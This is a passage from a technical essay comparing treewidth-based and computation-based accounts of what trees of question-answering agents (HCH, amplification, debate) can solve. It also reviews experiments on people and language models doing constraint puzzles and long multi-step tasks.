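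Ganian and Gründel combine the methods, so that an algorithm can use either as it moves through the bags. For any fixed bilateral treewidth, the running time is polynomial. The width affects the constant factor but not the degree.

Bilateral treewidth is a small constant on the parity formulas, but the two earlier measures, prefix pathwidth and dependency treewidth, are high. In the usual form of these formulas, one player sets the variables x1 through xn, the opponent then sets z, and a chain of running totals checks whether z differs from the parity of the x's. The opponent always wins by setting z equal to the parity.

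The algorithm takes a suitable decomposition as input. A decomposition is easy to compute for parity formulas, but Ganian and Gründel don't provide a fast way to find one for every formula. Their result restores part of the width account if the agents know how to split the problem and the split respects the order of the moves.

### The width of the calculation itself

So far, width has described the graph of the problem. We can also draw the graph of the calculation that solves it, which brings the two accounts much closer together. The comparison in this subsection is a new, unpublished derivation from the definitions of treewidth and from Hubinger's constructions.

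Suppose a machine has s memory cells and runs for t steps. As before, the graph has one node for each cell at each step. A cell's contents include the machine's state if the head is on that cell. Each constraint connects a cell's contents after a step to the contents of that cell and its two neighbours before the step. The result is a grid with some extra diagonal edges.

As with the 10 by 10 grid, we can number the nodes in reading order and use bags of consecutive nodes. A bag of s + 2 nodes is large enough to include a cell, its old value and the old values of its neighbours, so the width is s + 1. If the run is much shorter than the tape, we can number the nodes column by column instead and get a width of about 2t.

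No decomposition can do much better, because the graph contains an ordinary s by t grid, whose treewidth is the length of its shorter side. The width of the calculation is therefore min(s, t), up to a factor of about two. For long calculations, this is essentially the amount of memory in use. For example, a machine with 1,000 cells that runs for a million steps has a graph with about a billion nodes but a width of only about 1,000.

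This count treats every cell at every step as a separate unknown. A Turing machine with one head changes only one cell per step, so merging the unchanged copies can lower the width. If all the cells can change at every step, there may be nothing to merge.

Hubinger's chain that passes on the whole tape follows a decomposition of this grid. Each agent's bag can contain one row and the next. Every cell is then in some bag, every constraint fits within two neighbouring rows, and the bags that contain a given cell are next to each other, so all three conditions hold. Each agent needs context for about 2s symbols. On both accounts, the agents in this chain need enough context to hold the calculation's working memory.

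Any method that computes each value once and keeps it until its last use must at some moment store at least as many values as the treewidth. Each time the method computes a new value, that value and those already in memory can form a bag. Every constraint fits in the bag for the moment when the method applies it, and each value stays in memory for one unbroken period, so the bags containing it are connected. The bags therefore form a tree decomposition, and the largest must contain at least one more value than the treewidth, counting the new value.

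The cell-by-cell recursion avoids this limit by computing values more than once. An agent asks what was in a cell, uses the answer and forgets it. Another agent may ask for the same value much later, so the value's appearances are no longer connected and the lists don't form a tree decomposition. For a machine that fills 2^100 cells over at least as many steps, the grid's width is more than 2^100, but each agent needs little more than the original input and a few numbers of about 100 binary digits.

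The connectedness condition prevents two distant agents from giving the same unknown different values. In a calculation with fixed rules, everyone who correctly computes a cell gets the same answer, so the recursion can drop the condition, though agents then have to repeat work. If agents sometimes give different answers to the same question, recomputing no longer guarantees that the results are consistent.

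The questions can be very short. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, converts a run of T steps into a circuit with about T log T gates. Each gate's name consists of an address and a short label for the gate's type. The address has ⌈log₂(8T)⌉ bits, which is 103 bits for a run of 2^100 steps. Simple rules give the names of the gates that feed a named gate, so an agent that receives one gate's name can work out which questions to ask next without knowing anything else about the circuit.

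### Less memory for the whole calculation

Short contexts don't guarantee that the tree as a whole uses little memory, because a long chain of waiting agents can store a lot of information between them. In 2025, Ryan Williams proved that recomputing can also reduce the total. As Majumdar states the result, any calculation that takes time T on a Turing machine with several tapes can run in

O(√(T log T))

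space. A machine that runs for a trillion steps might fill about a trillion cells. The formula gives about 6.3 million, ignoring constant factors.

Williams's proof rewrites the calculation as a tree. It cuts the run into stretches of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells. A head can reach only a few blocks during one stretch, so the result of each stretch depends on a few earlier results, each about b symbols long. Tracing these dependencies back from the end gives a tree with about T/b levels, in which every node combines a few messages of length b.

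Evaluating this tree in the ordinary way doesn't save any memory, because each of the T/b levels stores a message of about b symbols while it waits, for a total of about T. Williams uses a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that lets all the levels share about b symbols of memory, with only about log b extra bits for each level. The total is then about b + (T/b) log b, which is smallest when b is around √(T log T).

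It is surprising that levels can share memory that is already full, but a small example shows how. Suppose two cells contain 5 and 7, and another part of the calculation will need these numbers later. We want to multiply x = 2 by y = 3 without using any other cells except one for the result. Helpers can add x to the first cell or y to the second, and can subtract them again afterwards. We let them do this in turn and combine the products of the two cells along the way:

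(5 + 2)(7 + 3) − (5 + 2)·7 − 5·(7 + 3) + 5·7 = 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6.

The result is 2 × 3, whatever numbers the cells contained at first, and both cells end up with their original contents. But the helpers had to work out x and y twice each, once to add them and once to subtract them. In a tree with many levels, this repetition multiplies at each level.

Agents in weak HCH can't use this trick directly, because each waiting agent keeps its own notes and no other agent can write on them. They can still follow Williams's tree with contexts proportional to b and a depth of about T/b, so shortening the context makes the tree proportionally deeper. The waiting agents then hold about T symbols in total. To reduce that total to √(T log T), they would need a shared memory that each agent can alter and then restore exactly.

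## How much context, depth and labour each account allows

Williams's tree gets deeper as its agents' contexts get shorter, and many of the other trees make similar trade-offs. The two accounts also tend to assume different budgets. Examples of the width account usually involve small trees, while the proofs for PSPACE and EXP allow exponentially many calls. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the budgets, we need a single model of a question tree that lets us vary each budget separately.

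### A machine that works like a question tree

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) provides such a model, the alternating Turing machine, which Yang and colleagues use in their second proof. When this machine has several possible next moves, it starts a separate process for each. The processes "communicate only with their parent or offspring". Each one reports "accept" or "reject" to its parent and ends, and the parent combines the reports with "or" or "and".

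If we think of each process as an agent, the machine's memory is the agents' context and its running time is the depth of the tree. The agents are more limited than Hugh, because they can answer only yes or no. But an agent can find out which symbol was in a cell by asking about each possible symbol in turn.

Chandra and colleagues proved that polynomial depth gives exactly PSPACE, that polynomial context with unlimited depth gives exactly EXP, and that logarithmic context with unlimited depth gives exactly P. Their proof for EXP traces the tape cell by cell, as Hubinger's did about forty years later.

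The PSPACE proof by Chandra and colleagues has to cover machines that run for exponentially many steps on a short tape. Hubinger's chain needs an agent for every step, while Chandra and colleagues repeatedly split the run in half. To check that a machine gets from tape A to tape B in 2^100 steps, an agent tries every possible halfway tape M. For each one, it asks whether the machine gets from A to M in 2^99 steps, and from M to B in another 2^99. After 100 rounds, each agent at the bottom has a single step to check.

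Halving makes the tree shallow but enormous. A tape with 100 two-symbol cells has 2^100 possible contents, so each agent asks 2^101 questions. HCH agents can avoid this because they can return a whole tape, so none of them has to guess its contents. One agent asks what the tape will contain after 2^99 steps, then asks the same question about the tape it gets back.

| Method | Longest answer | Depth | Calls |
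|---|---|---|---|
| One step per agent | one word | about 2^100 | about 2^100 |
| Halving, yes or no answers | one word | 101 | about 2^10,100 |
| Halving, tapes as answers | 100 symbols | 101 | about 2^101 |

All three trees solve the same problem. Allowing answers of 100 symbols removes nearly all of the extra calls, though 2^101 calls are still far too many to run.

### A limit on the number of calls

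Ruzzo added a limit on tree size in *Tree-size bounded alternation* (1980). According to *Hypertree Decompositions and Tractable Queries* (Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello, 1998), he showed that logarithmic context and a tree of polynomial size give exactly the class LOGCFL. A problem is in LOGCFL if a computer with logarithmic memory can translate it into the question of whether a string fits a context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested brackets. LOGCFL lies inside P, and polynomially many processors working in parallel can solve its problems in time proportional to only log² n.

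Logarithmic context can hold a few positions in the input but not the input itself. Chandra and colleagues therefore let a process write down a number i and receive the i-th symbol of the input.

*Complexity of Acyclic Conjunctive Queries* (2001), by the same three researchers who wrote about hypertree decompositions, places the width account on this scale. It proves that constraint problems with a tree-shaped structure are LOGCFL-complete and extends the result to problems of bounded treewidth. The agent for a bag guesses values for its variables, checks its constraints, and asks the agents for neighbouring bags to do the same without changing the shared variables. Logarithmic context is enough because, when the width is fixed, an agent holds only a fixed number of values and the name of its bag. *Computing LOGCFL certificates* covers the split as well, since it places the task of finding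 a tree decomposition of constant width in the version of LOGCFL for problems whose answers are longer than yes or no.

Conversely, any problem that agents can solve within Ruzzo's limits can be rewritten as a tree-shaped constraint problem, because such problems are complete for LOGCFL. The new variables may describe steps of a calculation rather than the original unknowns. For example, consider the problem of selecting links in a graph so that the number selected at each node is odd or even, as specified for that node. The graph can have very high width, but the problem has low width when written as a chain that keeps a running count of the nodes that require an odd number.

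Courcelle's theorem gives linear-time algorithms on graphs of bounded treewidth for every property expressible in monadic second-order logic, including whether a graph can be properly coloured with three colours. *Logspace Versions of the Theorems of Bodlaender and Courcelle* extends the theorem to logarithmic memory, so a single agent with very short notes can decide these properties without a tree of agents.

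The following limits put both accounts on one scale:

| Context per agent | Limit on the tree | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | polynomial size | LOGCFL |
| Logarithmic | none | P |
| Polynomial | polynomial size | NP |
| Polynomial | polynomial depth | PSPACE |
| Polynomial | none | EXP |

"Size" here leaves out failed guesses. If an "or" agent tries ten values and the tenth works, only the tenth counts. Under this definition, polynomial context and polynomial size give NP, because the successful part of the tree is a short proof that a computer can check. Real agents also have to spend computation on their failed guesses. If a tree makes only polynomially many calls in total and each call takes polynomial time, it can't solve anything outside P.

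The result that bounded-treewidth problems are in LOGCFL therefore doesn't conflict with the proofs that HCH reaches EXP, because both describe the same kind of tree under different resource limits. The accounts can still differ on which limits are realistic, and on whether agents could find a useful translation of a problem whose graph has high treewidth.

### Paying for failed guesses

On a narrow graph, working through the decisions in a good order keeps the number of failed guesses small. For example, a chain of 65 yes/no decisions has 64 links. Agents who work from one end without storing answers can make up to 2^64 − 1 calls. If each agent instead tries both values of the middle decision and asks about each half separately, it asks four questions, and six rounds of halving reduce the chain to single links. The whole tree then contains 21,845 calls, including those needed to try every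 combination of values for the two ends.

Halving requires many more agents on wider graphs. Suppose the decisions form a grid 10 cells high and 1,023 columns long, which has treewidth 10. An agent can fix the middle column in 1,024 ways, each leading to two questions. After nine rounds, there are 2^99 agents at the bottom, each with a single column left. But a question contains only a stretch of the grid and the values at its two ends, so there are at most about a billion different questions. Memoisation therefore makes the task possible if the tree can store that many answers.

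Some overhead of this kind seems unavoidable. Alekhnovich and Razborov's algorithm solves SAT on a formula of treewidth k in time and memory that are each at most 2^O(k) multiplied by a polynomial. *Width-parameterized SAT* (Allender, Chen and colleagues, 2012) shows that, under assumptions from complexity theory, no algorithm can match this time with only polynomial memory. The width account therefore relies on stored tables to keep computation fast once the width is allowed to grow.

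### What the large trees cost

The QBF recursion can be run on small formulas. If every agent tries both values of its variable and takes one second, the costs are:

| Variables | Depth | Calls | Time with one agent working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 2.1 million | 24 days |
| 40 | 41 | 2.2 trillion | 70,000 years |
| 60 | 61 | 2.3 billion billion | 73 billion years |

With a million agents working at once, a formula with 40 variables would take about 25 days, but one with 60 would take about 73,000 years. Only an unlimited supply of agents, as in HCH, could finish the 60-variable formula in a minute or two.

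Good guesses reduce these numbers, because an agent in charge of a "there exists" variable can stop as soon as one reply is true. If a true formula has 60 variables that alternate between the two quantifiers, and the agents always try the winning value first, about a billion agents at the bottom have to work. A debate follows just one path, which is possible only because the debaters already know which moves win.

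The cell-by-cell recursion depends even more heavily on memoisation. In the version by Chandra and colleagues, the machine's state is written on the tape next to the head, so each symbol depends on at most four symbols one step earlier. If agents return symbols instead of guessing them, each agent asks four questions. We can count the total calls, and the different questions among them, for one symbol at the end of a run:

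| Steps of the machine | Calls without memoisation | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 million | 176 |
| 100 | about 2 × 10^60 | 15,251 |
| 1,000 | about 10^602 | 1.5 million |

Even with memoisation, the agents do far more work than the machine they simulate. A run of 1,000 steps takes them 1.5 million calls, a number that grows with the square of the running time. Yang and colleagues treat memoisation as an addition to their basic model, so their EXP theorem doesn't assume it. If the whole tape fits in one context, their shallow construction takes much less work, because the tokens it generates grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Asking for one cell at a time is worth the extra work only when the tape is too long to fit.

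For a run of 2^100 steps, there are still about 2.4 × 10^60 different questions. A better-designed tree might need fewer, but because EXP is larger than P, agents who each do polynomial work must make more than polynomially many calls on some problems in EXP, whatever the design. The corresponding claim about QBFs relies on the unproved assumption that PSPACE is larger than P.

Each new token takes less computation when the context is short, because a transformer compares it with all the text in its active context. Yang and colleagues measured active context length in models that search for forced wins in Go on a 4 by 4 board. Across 10,000 positions, the longest active context was 16,356 tokens for a model that kept its whole search in context, 595 for one that erased and summarised its notes, and 54 for the recursive model.

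### What a trained model can save

Amplification trains a model to answer in one call questions that would otherwise take a whole subtree of calls. If a model could answer every QBF with 20 variables, a tree for 40 variables could stop after 20 rounds and make 2.1 million calls instead of 2.2 trillion. A tree for 60 variables would need 2.2 trillion calls even with the model. The model makes both trees about a million times smaller, but each extra variable still doubles the number of calls.

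Training might seem to avoid the doubling. Once the model is reliable on 20 variables, a person can work out an answer for 21 variables with two calls to it, and the model can learn from such examples. Forty such rounds would take it from 20 to 60 variables, and each example would need only two calls.

The training examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible formulas, so the model has to find a rule that works on the rest. If PSPACE is larger than P, no model that does polynomial work per answer can solve all QBFs, however many rounds of training it gets. The same is true of EXP-complete problems, without any assumption.

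A model could still learn a rule for the formulas that people ask about. It would work like a table of stored answers that also covers new questions. A reader of Hubinger's 2020 post on complexity classes gave the example of an AI estimating the efficiency of a new wind turbine. The AI might invent a faster way to solve the airflow equations. In that case, the task never required exponential computation, and people had not yet written the right program.

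### How much of the input each agent has to read

The PSPACE and EXP results let each agent read the entire input, and recursion can't shorten what an agent has to read. Yang and colleagues put the original puzzle in every context in their experiments on SAT puzzles. They warn that if the answer is somewhere in a long document, recursion helps only after the model has found the relevant passage or can retrieve it.

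A person with 15 minutes can take in only a fixed amount of context, however large the problem is. At 250 words a minute, they can read 3,750 words if they do nothing else. Suppose every pair of variables in a formula shares a condition that takes three words to write. With 50 variables there are 1,225 conditions, or 3,675 words, which they can just finish. With 51 variables they run out of time. Adding more people to the tree doesn't help if each of them has to read the whole formula.

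The clearest advantage of low width is that it limits how much each agent must read. In a chain of a million decisions, each agent needs to read only the condition that links its two decisions. If the decisions are densely linked, the agents need another way to avoid reading everything.

One way is to let the copies of Hugh look up parts of the input by position, as the alternating machine does. Weak HCH doesn't allow this, because each copy sees only the text in its question. A read-only pointer to the original input would be enough, and it wouldn't give the tree the full power of strong HCH. The pointer always refers to the same text, so the argument that short questions can't take the tree beyond EXP still holds.

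With lookups, logarithmic context is a better model of the 15-minute person than polynomial context. When a document grows from a thousand words to a billion, the number that identifies a word grows only from four digits to ten. A strictly fixed context would eventually be too small to hold that number if the document kept growing. Under the logarithmic model, a tree of such people corresponds to P if it can make any number of calls, and to LOGCFL if the tree's size is also limited. The QBF recursion doesn't fit within logarithmic context even with lookups, because an agent near the bottom has to know the value of every variable that the agents above it have set.

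### Do results about optimal models matter?

The amount of computation these trees require led to a dispute in the comments on Hubinger's 2020 post. One reader argued that we can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P. If PSPACE is larger than P, optimal models trained by amplification or debate would solve such problems, so we can't build them. The existing arguments that these methods are safe are about optimal models, so the reader concluded that those arguments would not establish the safety of any model we could build.

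Another commenter replied that P is only an analogy for what humans can do. The proofs start with a judge who can solve problems in P and show how a training method extends that ability. On that reading, the reader's first premise would be that we can't build machines that solve problems humans can't, which is much less plausible. The reader objected that Hubinger's proofs depend on a literal polynomial-time human, who spends time on steps that people would not normally take.

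The commenter also defended results about optimal models as a sanity check. He trusts a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards, more if someone has proved that it would reach the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. Nobody expects those conditions to hold, but a method that fails even under them would be suspect. He still found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because he doesn't expect amplification to work by simulating Turing machines. The debate proof works by narrowing a disagreement step by step, which is close to why people expect debate to encourage honesty.

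The analogy answers the objection to using P as a model of human ability, but it doesn't make an exponentially large tree feasible. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones. He didn't think this was necessarily a problem for the training methods, since researchers could look for guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal.

How much this matters depends on the size of the questions. Even if no machine can solve problems outside P, a machine could still answer every QBF with 20 variables correctly. A tree of 2.1 million reliable calls would be enough, and we could compare a trained model with that tree on any formula. With 60 variables, the full tree would be too large to run for even one hard formula, so a safety argument would need some other way to tell when the model is wrong.

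## Experiments on what predicts success, in people and in language models

Smaller problems can show what makes agents fail, even when a full tree is too large to run. If the width account describes real agents, they should do worse as treewidth rises, even on problems of the same size. If the computation account describes them, an agent that can reliably carry out each step of a search should be able to solve puzzles whose variables are densely linked. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas, mostly on people or models working alone.

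### People on narrow and wide networks

In *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems* (2023), Reichman, Lieder and colleagues tested whether people find a problem harder when its treewidth is higher. Participants in their online experiments chose activities, such as working out at the gym, to achieve goals, such as getting fit. Each of the 24 activities achieved four goals, and each of the 24 goals could be achieved by any one of four activities.

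The researchers built 20 networks of activities and goals, each with 48 nodes and 96 links, but with treewidths ranging from 5 to 14. They made most of the higher-treewidth networks by rewiring randomly chosen links in a low-treewidth one. Each participant worked on one randomly assigned network.

| Experiment | People recruited | Task | Correlation between treewidth and success |
|---|---|---|---|
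| 1 | 655 | achieve every goal with as few activities as possible | −0.59 |
| 2 | 545 | achieve as many goals as possible with five activities | −0.48 |
| 3 | 600 | as in experiment 1, with familiar goals and a plainer display | −0.76 |

Success here means the share of people on each network who found a best possible solution. All three correlations are statistically significant. In the first experiment, the share fell from more than 90% at treewidth 5 to about 30% at treewidth 14. People didn't take significantly longer on networks with higher treewidth.

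The participants probably didn't use anything like the message-passing method, since just computing the treewidth took a cluster of computers up to 40 hours for most of the networks. Reichman and colleagues suggest that people use simple strategies, such as picking whichever activity achieves the most remaining goals. These strategies work better on a tree-like network because a choice in one part has little effect elsewhere.

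Other features of the networks predicted success about as well as treewidth did. In the first experiment, the average distance between nodes had a slightly stronger correlation with success (0.65) than treewidth did. The effects of these features are hard to separate because random rewiring changes many of them at once and there were only 20 networks.

In the second experiment, the strongest predictor was the number of ways to build a best solution one activity at a time, with a correlation of 0.73. People chose five activities and could add them in any of 120 orders, so this number is 120 times the number of best solutions. Every network offers the same 42,504 ways to choose five activities out of 24. The predictor therefore measures how likely a search is to find a best choice, rather than a property of the graph. Treewidth was the stronger predictor in the third experiment (−0.76 against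 0.56), and Reichman and colleagues consider resemblance to a tree more robust as a predictor.

The effect of treewidth also became undetectable when the task was too hard. In a follow-up experiment, some goals were worth more than others, and people had to maximise the total value. Only 7% found the best solution.

These experiments suggest that a person at the bottom of a tree would make fewer mistakes on a narrow piece of a problem than on a wide piece of the same size. They don't show that a tree of people would succeed on narrow problems, because the participants worked alone and could see the whole network.

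### Showing a model one bag at a time

*An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* applies the same idea to language models. Its method, ACONIC, shows a model the clauses from one bag at a time. In the comparison condition, the model sees every clause. The logic puzzles come from SATBench, a set of SAT formulas rewritten as stories.

Llama-3-70B attempted all the puzzles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted a random half of them. Showing one bag at a time raised Llama's solve rate from 21.5% to 36.5% and Claude's from 49.3% to 58.1%. The story and the current values stayed in view, so the method narrows the model's focus more than it shortens its context.

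The paper also plots each success and failure against the puzzle's treewidth and its number of bags. When the models were given every clause, the more bags a puzzle had, the lower the treewidth they could handle. The paper interprets this as a limit on "total task complexity". Claude's limit was higher than Llama's, and ACONIC raised both.

The number of variables may be a simpler explanation for this trade-off. If no bag lies inside another, the treewidth and the number of bags add up to at most the number of variables. The chain of 60 decisions has treewidth 1 and 59 bags, the 10 by 10 grid has treewidth 10 and 90 bags, and 100 fully linked variables have treewidth 99 and a single bag. In all three cases, the sum equals the number of variables. A model that failed whenever a puzzle had too many variables could therefore produce the same kind of trade-off, even if width had no effect.

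The width account predicts a different curve. Increasing the treewidth by one doubles the size of the largest table, so it should add about as much work as doubling the number of bags. The paper doesn't test which curve fits its results better.

A comparison with Tree of Thoughts also weakens the case for width. In that method, the model proposes several next steps and explores the most promising ones, without using the variable graph. Llama solved 34.8% of the puzzles this way, only slightly fewer than with ACONIC. A broader search can therefore produce most of the improvement over the comparison condition.

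ACONIC is much cheaper, though. The paper compares four methods on a smaller sample, chosen to cover the full range of treewidths and bag counts:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning with every clause in view | 22.0% | 24,179 |
| Divide and conquer | 22.0% | 129,201 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 26.8% | 209,976 |
| ACONIC | 29.3% | 19,247 |

These percentages fit a sample of 41 puzzles, which would mean ACONIC solved just one more than Tree of Thoughts, though it used less than a tenth of the tokens. Splitting a task doesn't help much if the pieces still depend on one another. Divide and conquer, which splits the puzzle into independent subquestions, used five times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step reasoning and solved no more puzzles.

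ACONIC's other test was Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. ACONIC got 56.09% of the queries right, compared with 50.68% for Tree of Thoughts, and did better at every level of difficulty. But ACONIC also removes tables that the question doesn't need, and a final agent corrects small errors in the query. Either step could account for some of the improvement.

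Software found the tree decomposition in both tests, so the results show that a good decomposition can help a model, but not that a model could find one itself.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both from 2024, and newer models solve most SATBench puzzles without any decomposition. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which puzzles a model would get right. They gave 200 of the puzzles to four recent models, ten times each.

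Their simplest predictor gives every puzzle the model's average success rate, so its error reveals roughly what that average was. Working backwards from the published errors gives these estimates:

| Model | Estimated success on SATBench |
|---|---|
| Inkling | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with its thinking mode off | 80% |

SATBench is too easy to show whether seeing one bag at a time would help models that solve more than 90% of the puzzles unaided. ACONIC's results may still apply to newer models on harder puzzles, but SATBench can't test whether they do.

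Hong and colleagues found that the structure of the constraints helps predict success. They had a language model list the variables and constraints in each problem, and software turned the list into a graph. Across seven benchmarks, predictions based on the graph ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the best method that didn't use the graph and 50% for guessing. The predictions combined many features of the graphs, including their size, and the experiment didn't vary treewidth on its own.

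One pair of their puzzles shows how much the question can matter when the constraints stay the same. Both describe a tournament with seven golfers. Amy finished last, Ana third from last and Eve third, while Eli finished ahead of Dan, Dan ahead of Ada, and Ada ahead of Mel. Qwen3.5-9B was right all ten times when asked who finished last, but wrong all ten times when asked who finished second to last.

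The first answer appears directly in the clues. To find the second, the model has to order Eli, Dan, Ada and Mel in the four remaining places, which puts Mel second to last. The number of steps can explain the difference, but the treewidth of the variable graph can't, because the golfers constrain one another in exactly the same way in both puzzles. However, Hong and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur.

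### Cutting up the search

Yang and colleagues used SATBench to test the approach behind the computation account. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, to search for a solution by calling itself. The search is the QBF recursion with only "there exists" quantifiers, except that it abandons a branch as soon as it reaches a contradiction.

Besides the whole puzzle, each context contains the values chosen so far and the clauses that remain. The trained model only had to say whether each puzzle had a solution, so guessing would be right half the time:

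| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |

The hard puzzles have 31 to 50 clauses. The recursive model trained only on puzzles with at most 30 clauses and 15 variables, so its score on the hard ones suggests it learned some of the search procedure. But the test used only 100 puzzles at each level, which gives the 64% a margin of error of about nine points.

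The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. The other models only received prompts, while the recursive model had trained on thousands of words of worked searches for puzzles of this kind. Separating the effect of recursion from that of training would require a control in which the same model trains on the same searches but can't call itself. Yang and colleagues ran this control for Go but not for SAT.

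Yang and colleagues trained a much smaller Go network, with 3.18 million parameters, on an exact solver's searches for forced wins on the 4 by 4 board. They compared the recursive version with one that kept the whole search in context and with PENCIL, which summarised its notes. All three had the same design and number of training updates.

| Method | Positions like those in training | Longer searches |
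|---|---|---|
| Whole search in one context | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursive model | 91.8% | 38.5% |

In these scores, a search counts as correct only if it matches the solver's search exactly. On positions like those in training, all three versions gave the right result at least 96% of the time, but some of those answers came from shortcuts or faulty searches. When Yang and colleagues accepted any search that formed a valid proof, the recursive model scored 96.9%, PENCIL 90.6% and the single-context version 81.6%.

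The large gap on longer searches is the best evidence from these experiments that dividing the calculation helps. A longer search needs more calls, but each call can closely resemble those in the training data. A version that keeps everything in one context has to process longer texts than those it was trained on. Still, the recursive model failed to reproduce most of the longer searches.

The result concerns what a network learns rather than what it could compute in principle. A single context can hold the entire search on a board this small, so Yang and colleagues' theorems about deep recursion don't explain why the recursive model did better.

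### Two ways to divide the same puzzles

Although ACONIC and the recursive SAT model use the same benchmark, we can't compare their scores directly:

| | ACONIC | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses in view | those in one bag | the whole puzzle |
| Who chooses the split | software | the model, one variable at a time |
| Training on the task | none | fine-tuning on worked searches |
| Answer required | a value for every variable | yes or no |

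ACONIC, which divides the problem, and the recursive model, which divides the search, both improved on the baselines their researchers chose, so neither result counts against the other account. Data on when each method fails would be more informative. If width limits the recursive model, that model should fail more often on wide puzzles than on narrow ones that need an equally long search. Yang and colleagues grouped their puzzles by number of clauses and didn't report treewidth. Adding clauses can make a puzzle wider and also change how long the search takes, so the drop from 95% on medium puzzles to 64% on hard ones fits either account.

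The puzzles are also too small to reach the limits the theories describe. With 15 variables, the treewidth can't exceed 14, and even a search that tried every combination would need only 65,535 calls.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

Most practical tasks don't come as lists of variables and clauses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, including tests of financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one single-agent design and four team designs. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

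On average, teams did no better than single agents, but the results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, a benchmark based on making objects in *Minecraft*, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. The teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how the tasks divide. In a financial task, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a grid and makes the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which a single agent could do in one step, and another to check the supplies, which a single agent could already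 see. The extra messages used up effort that the team needed for the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in how well a single agent does. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The single agent was above that level in PlanCraft and below it in financial analysis, so the contrast could partly reflect how much room there was for improvement.

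The study's statistical model doesn't settle the question either. With 20 parameters, including measures of how the agents coordinated, it predicted 37.3% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A version with four parameters, based on the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, predicted 36.0%.

Neither the width account nor the computation account predicts that teams should fail at sequential tasks. A simple chain of steps has treewidth 1, and the computation account lets each agent take one step. But both accounts leave out coordination. When each step is easy and the budget is fixed, explaining a step to another agent can take more effort than doing it. The teams in this study were also small and shallow, so the results don't show how a deep tree would perform on a task too large for any single agent.

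### Structure, size and search length

None of these studies varies treewidth and the size of the search independently. Reichman and colleagues came closest in their second experiment, which kept the number of possible choices fixed while treewidth changed. But the number of best choices also differed between networks, and that number predicted success better than treewidth did.

Other studies of language models show that a problem's size and complexity class are both poor guides to its difficulty. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) compares tasks on graphs of similar size. Models usually did worse on more complex tasks of the same type, but the type of reasoning a task required often mattered more than its complexity. One model, Light-R1-32B, scored 100% on an NP-hard task that involved listing possibilities but 62% on a task solvable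 in linear time.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) attributes the difficulty of its hardest problems to their structure rather than their size. These include Tseitin formulas, which express the parity problem about selecting links in a network. A simple count settles that problem, so models can fail to find a solution even when a short one exists.

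*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) comes closer to separating the features of a search, because it tests models on finding a path through a graph and varies the depth of the search and the number of branches separately. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 found the complete path only 10% of the time with two branches and never with more. The paper reports that limits on answer length did not cause the drops in accuracy. But it doesn't vary treewidth, and an ordinary computer can find such paths quickly on any graph, whatever its treewidth.

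## Limits that come from the agents: errors, missing context and finding the split

The theorems about trees assume that every agent answers correctly, receives the information it needs and knows how to split its question. All three assumptions often fail for people and models, and these failures can prevent a tree from solving even a problem that has low treewidth and is well inside P.

### Errors that add up

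If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right. For a million steps, the chance is less than one in 10^400.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got past this limit on one long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks, each smaller than the one below it, sits on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

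Their system, MAKER, uses a fresh call to a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each move. The model receives the positions of the disks, the previous move and a simple rule. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. It returns its move and the new positions, and a program passes these to the next call.

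The program also puts every move to a vote. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This formula gives the following chances of getting all 1,048,575 moves right:

| Lead required (k) | Each vote right 99% of the time | Each vote right 99.9% of the time |
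|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
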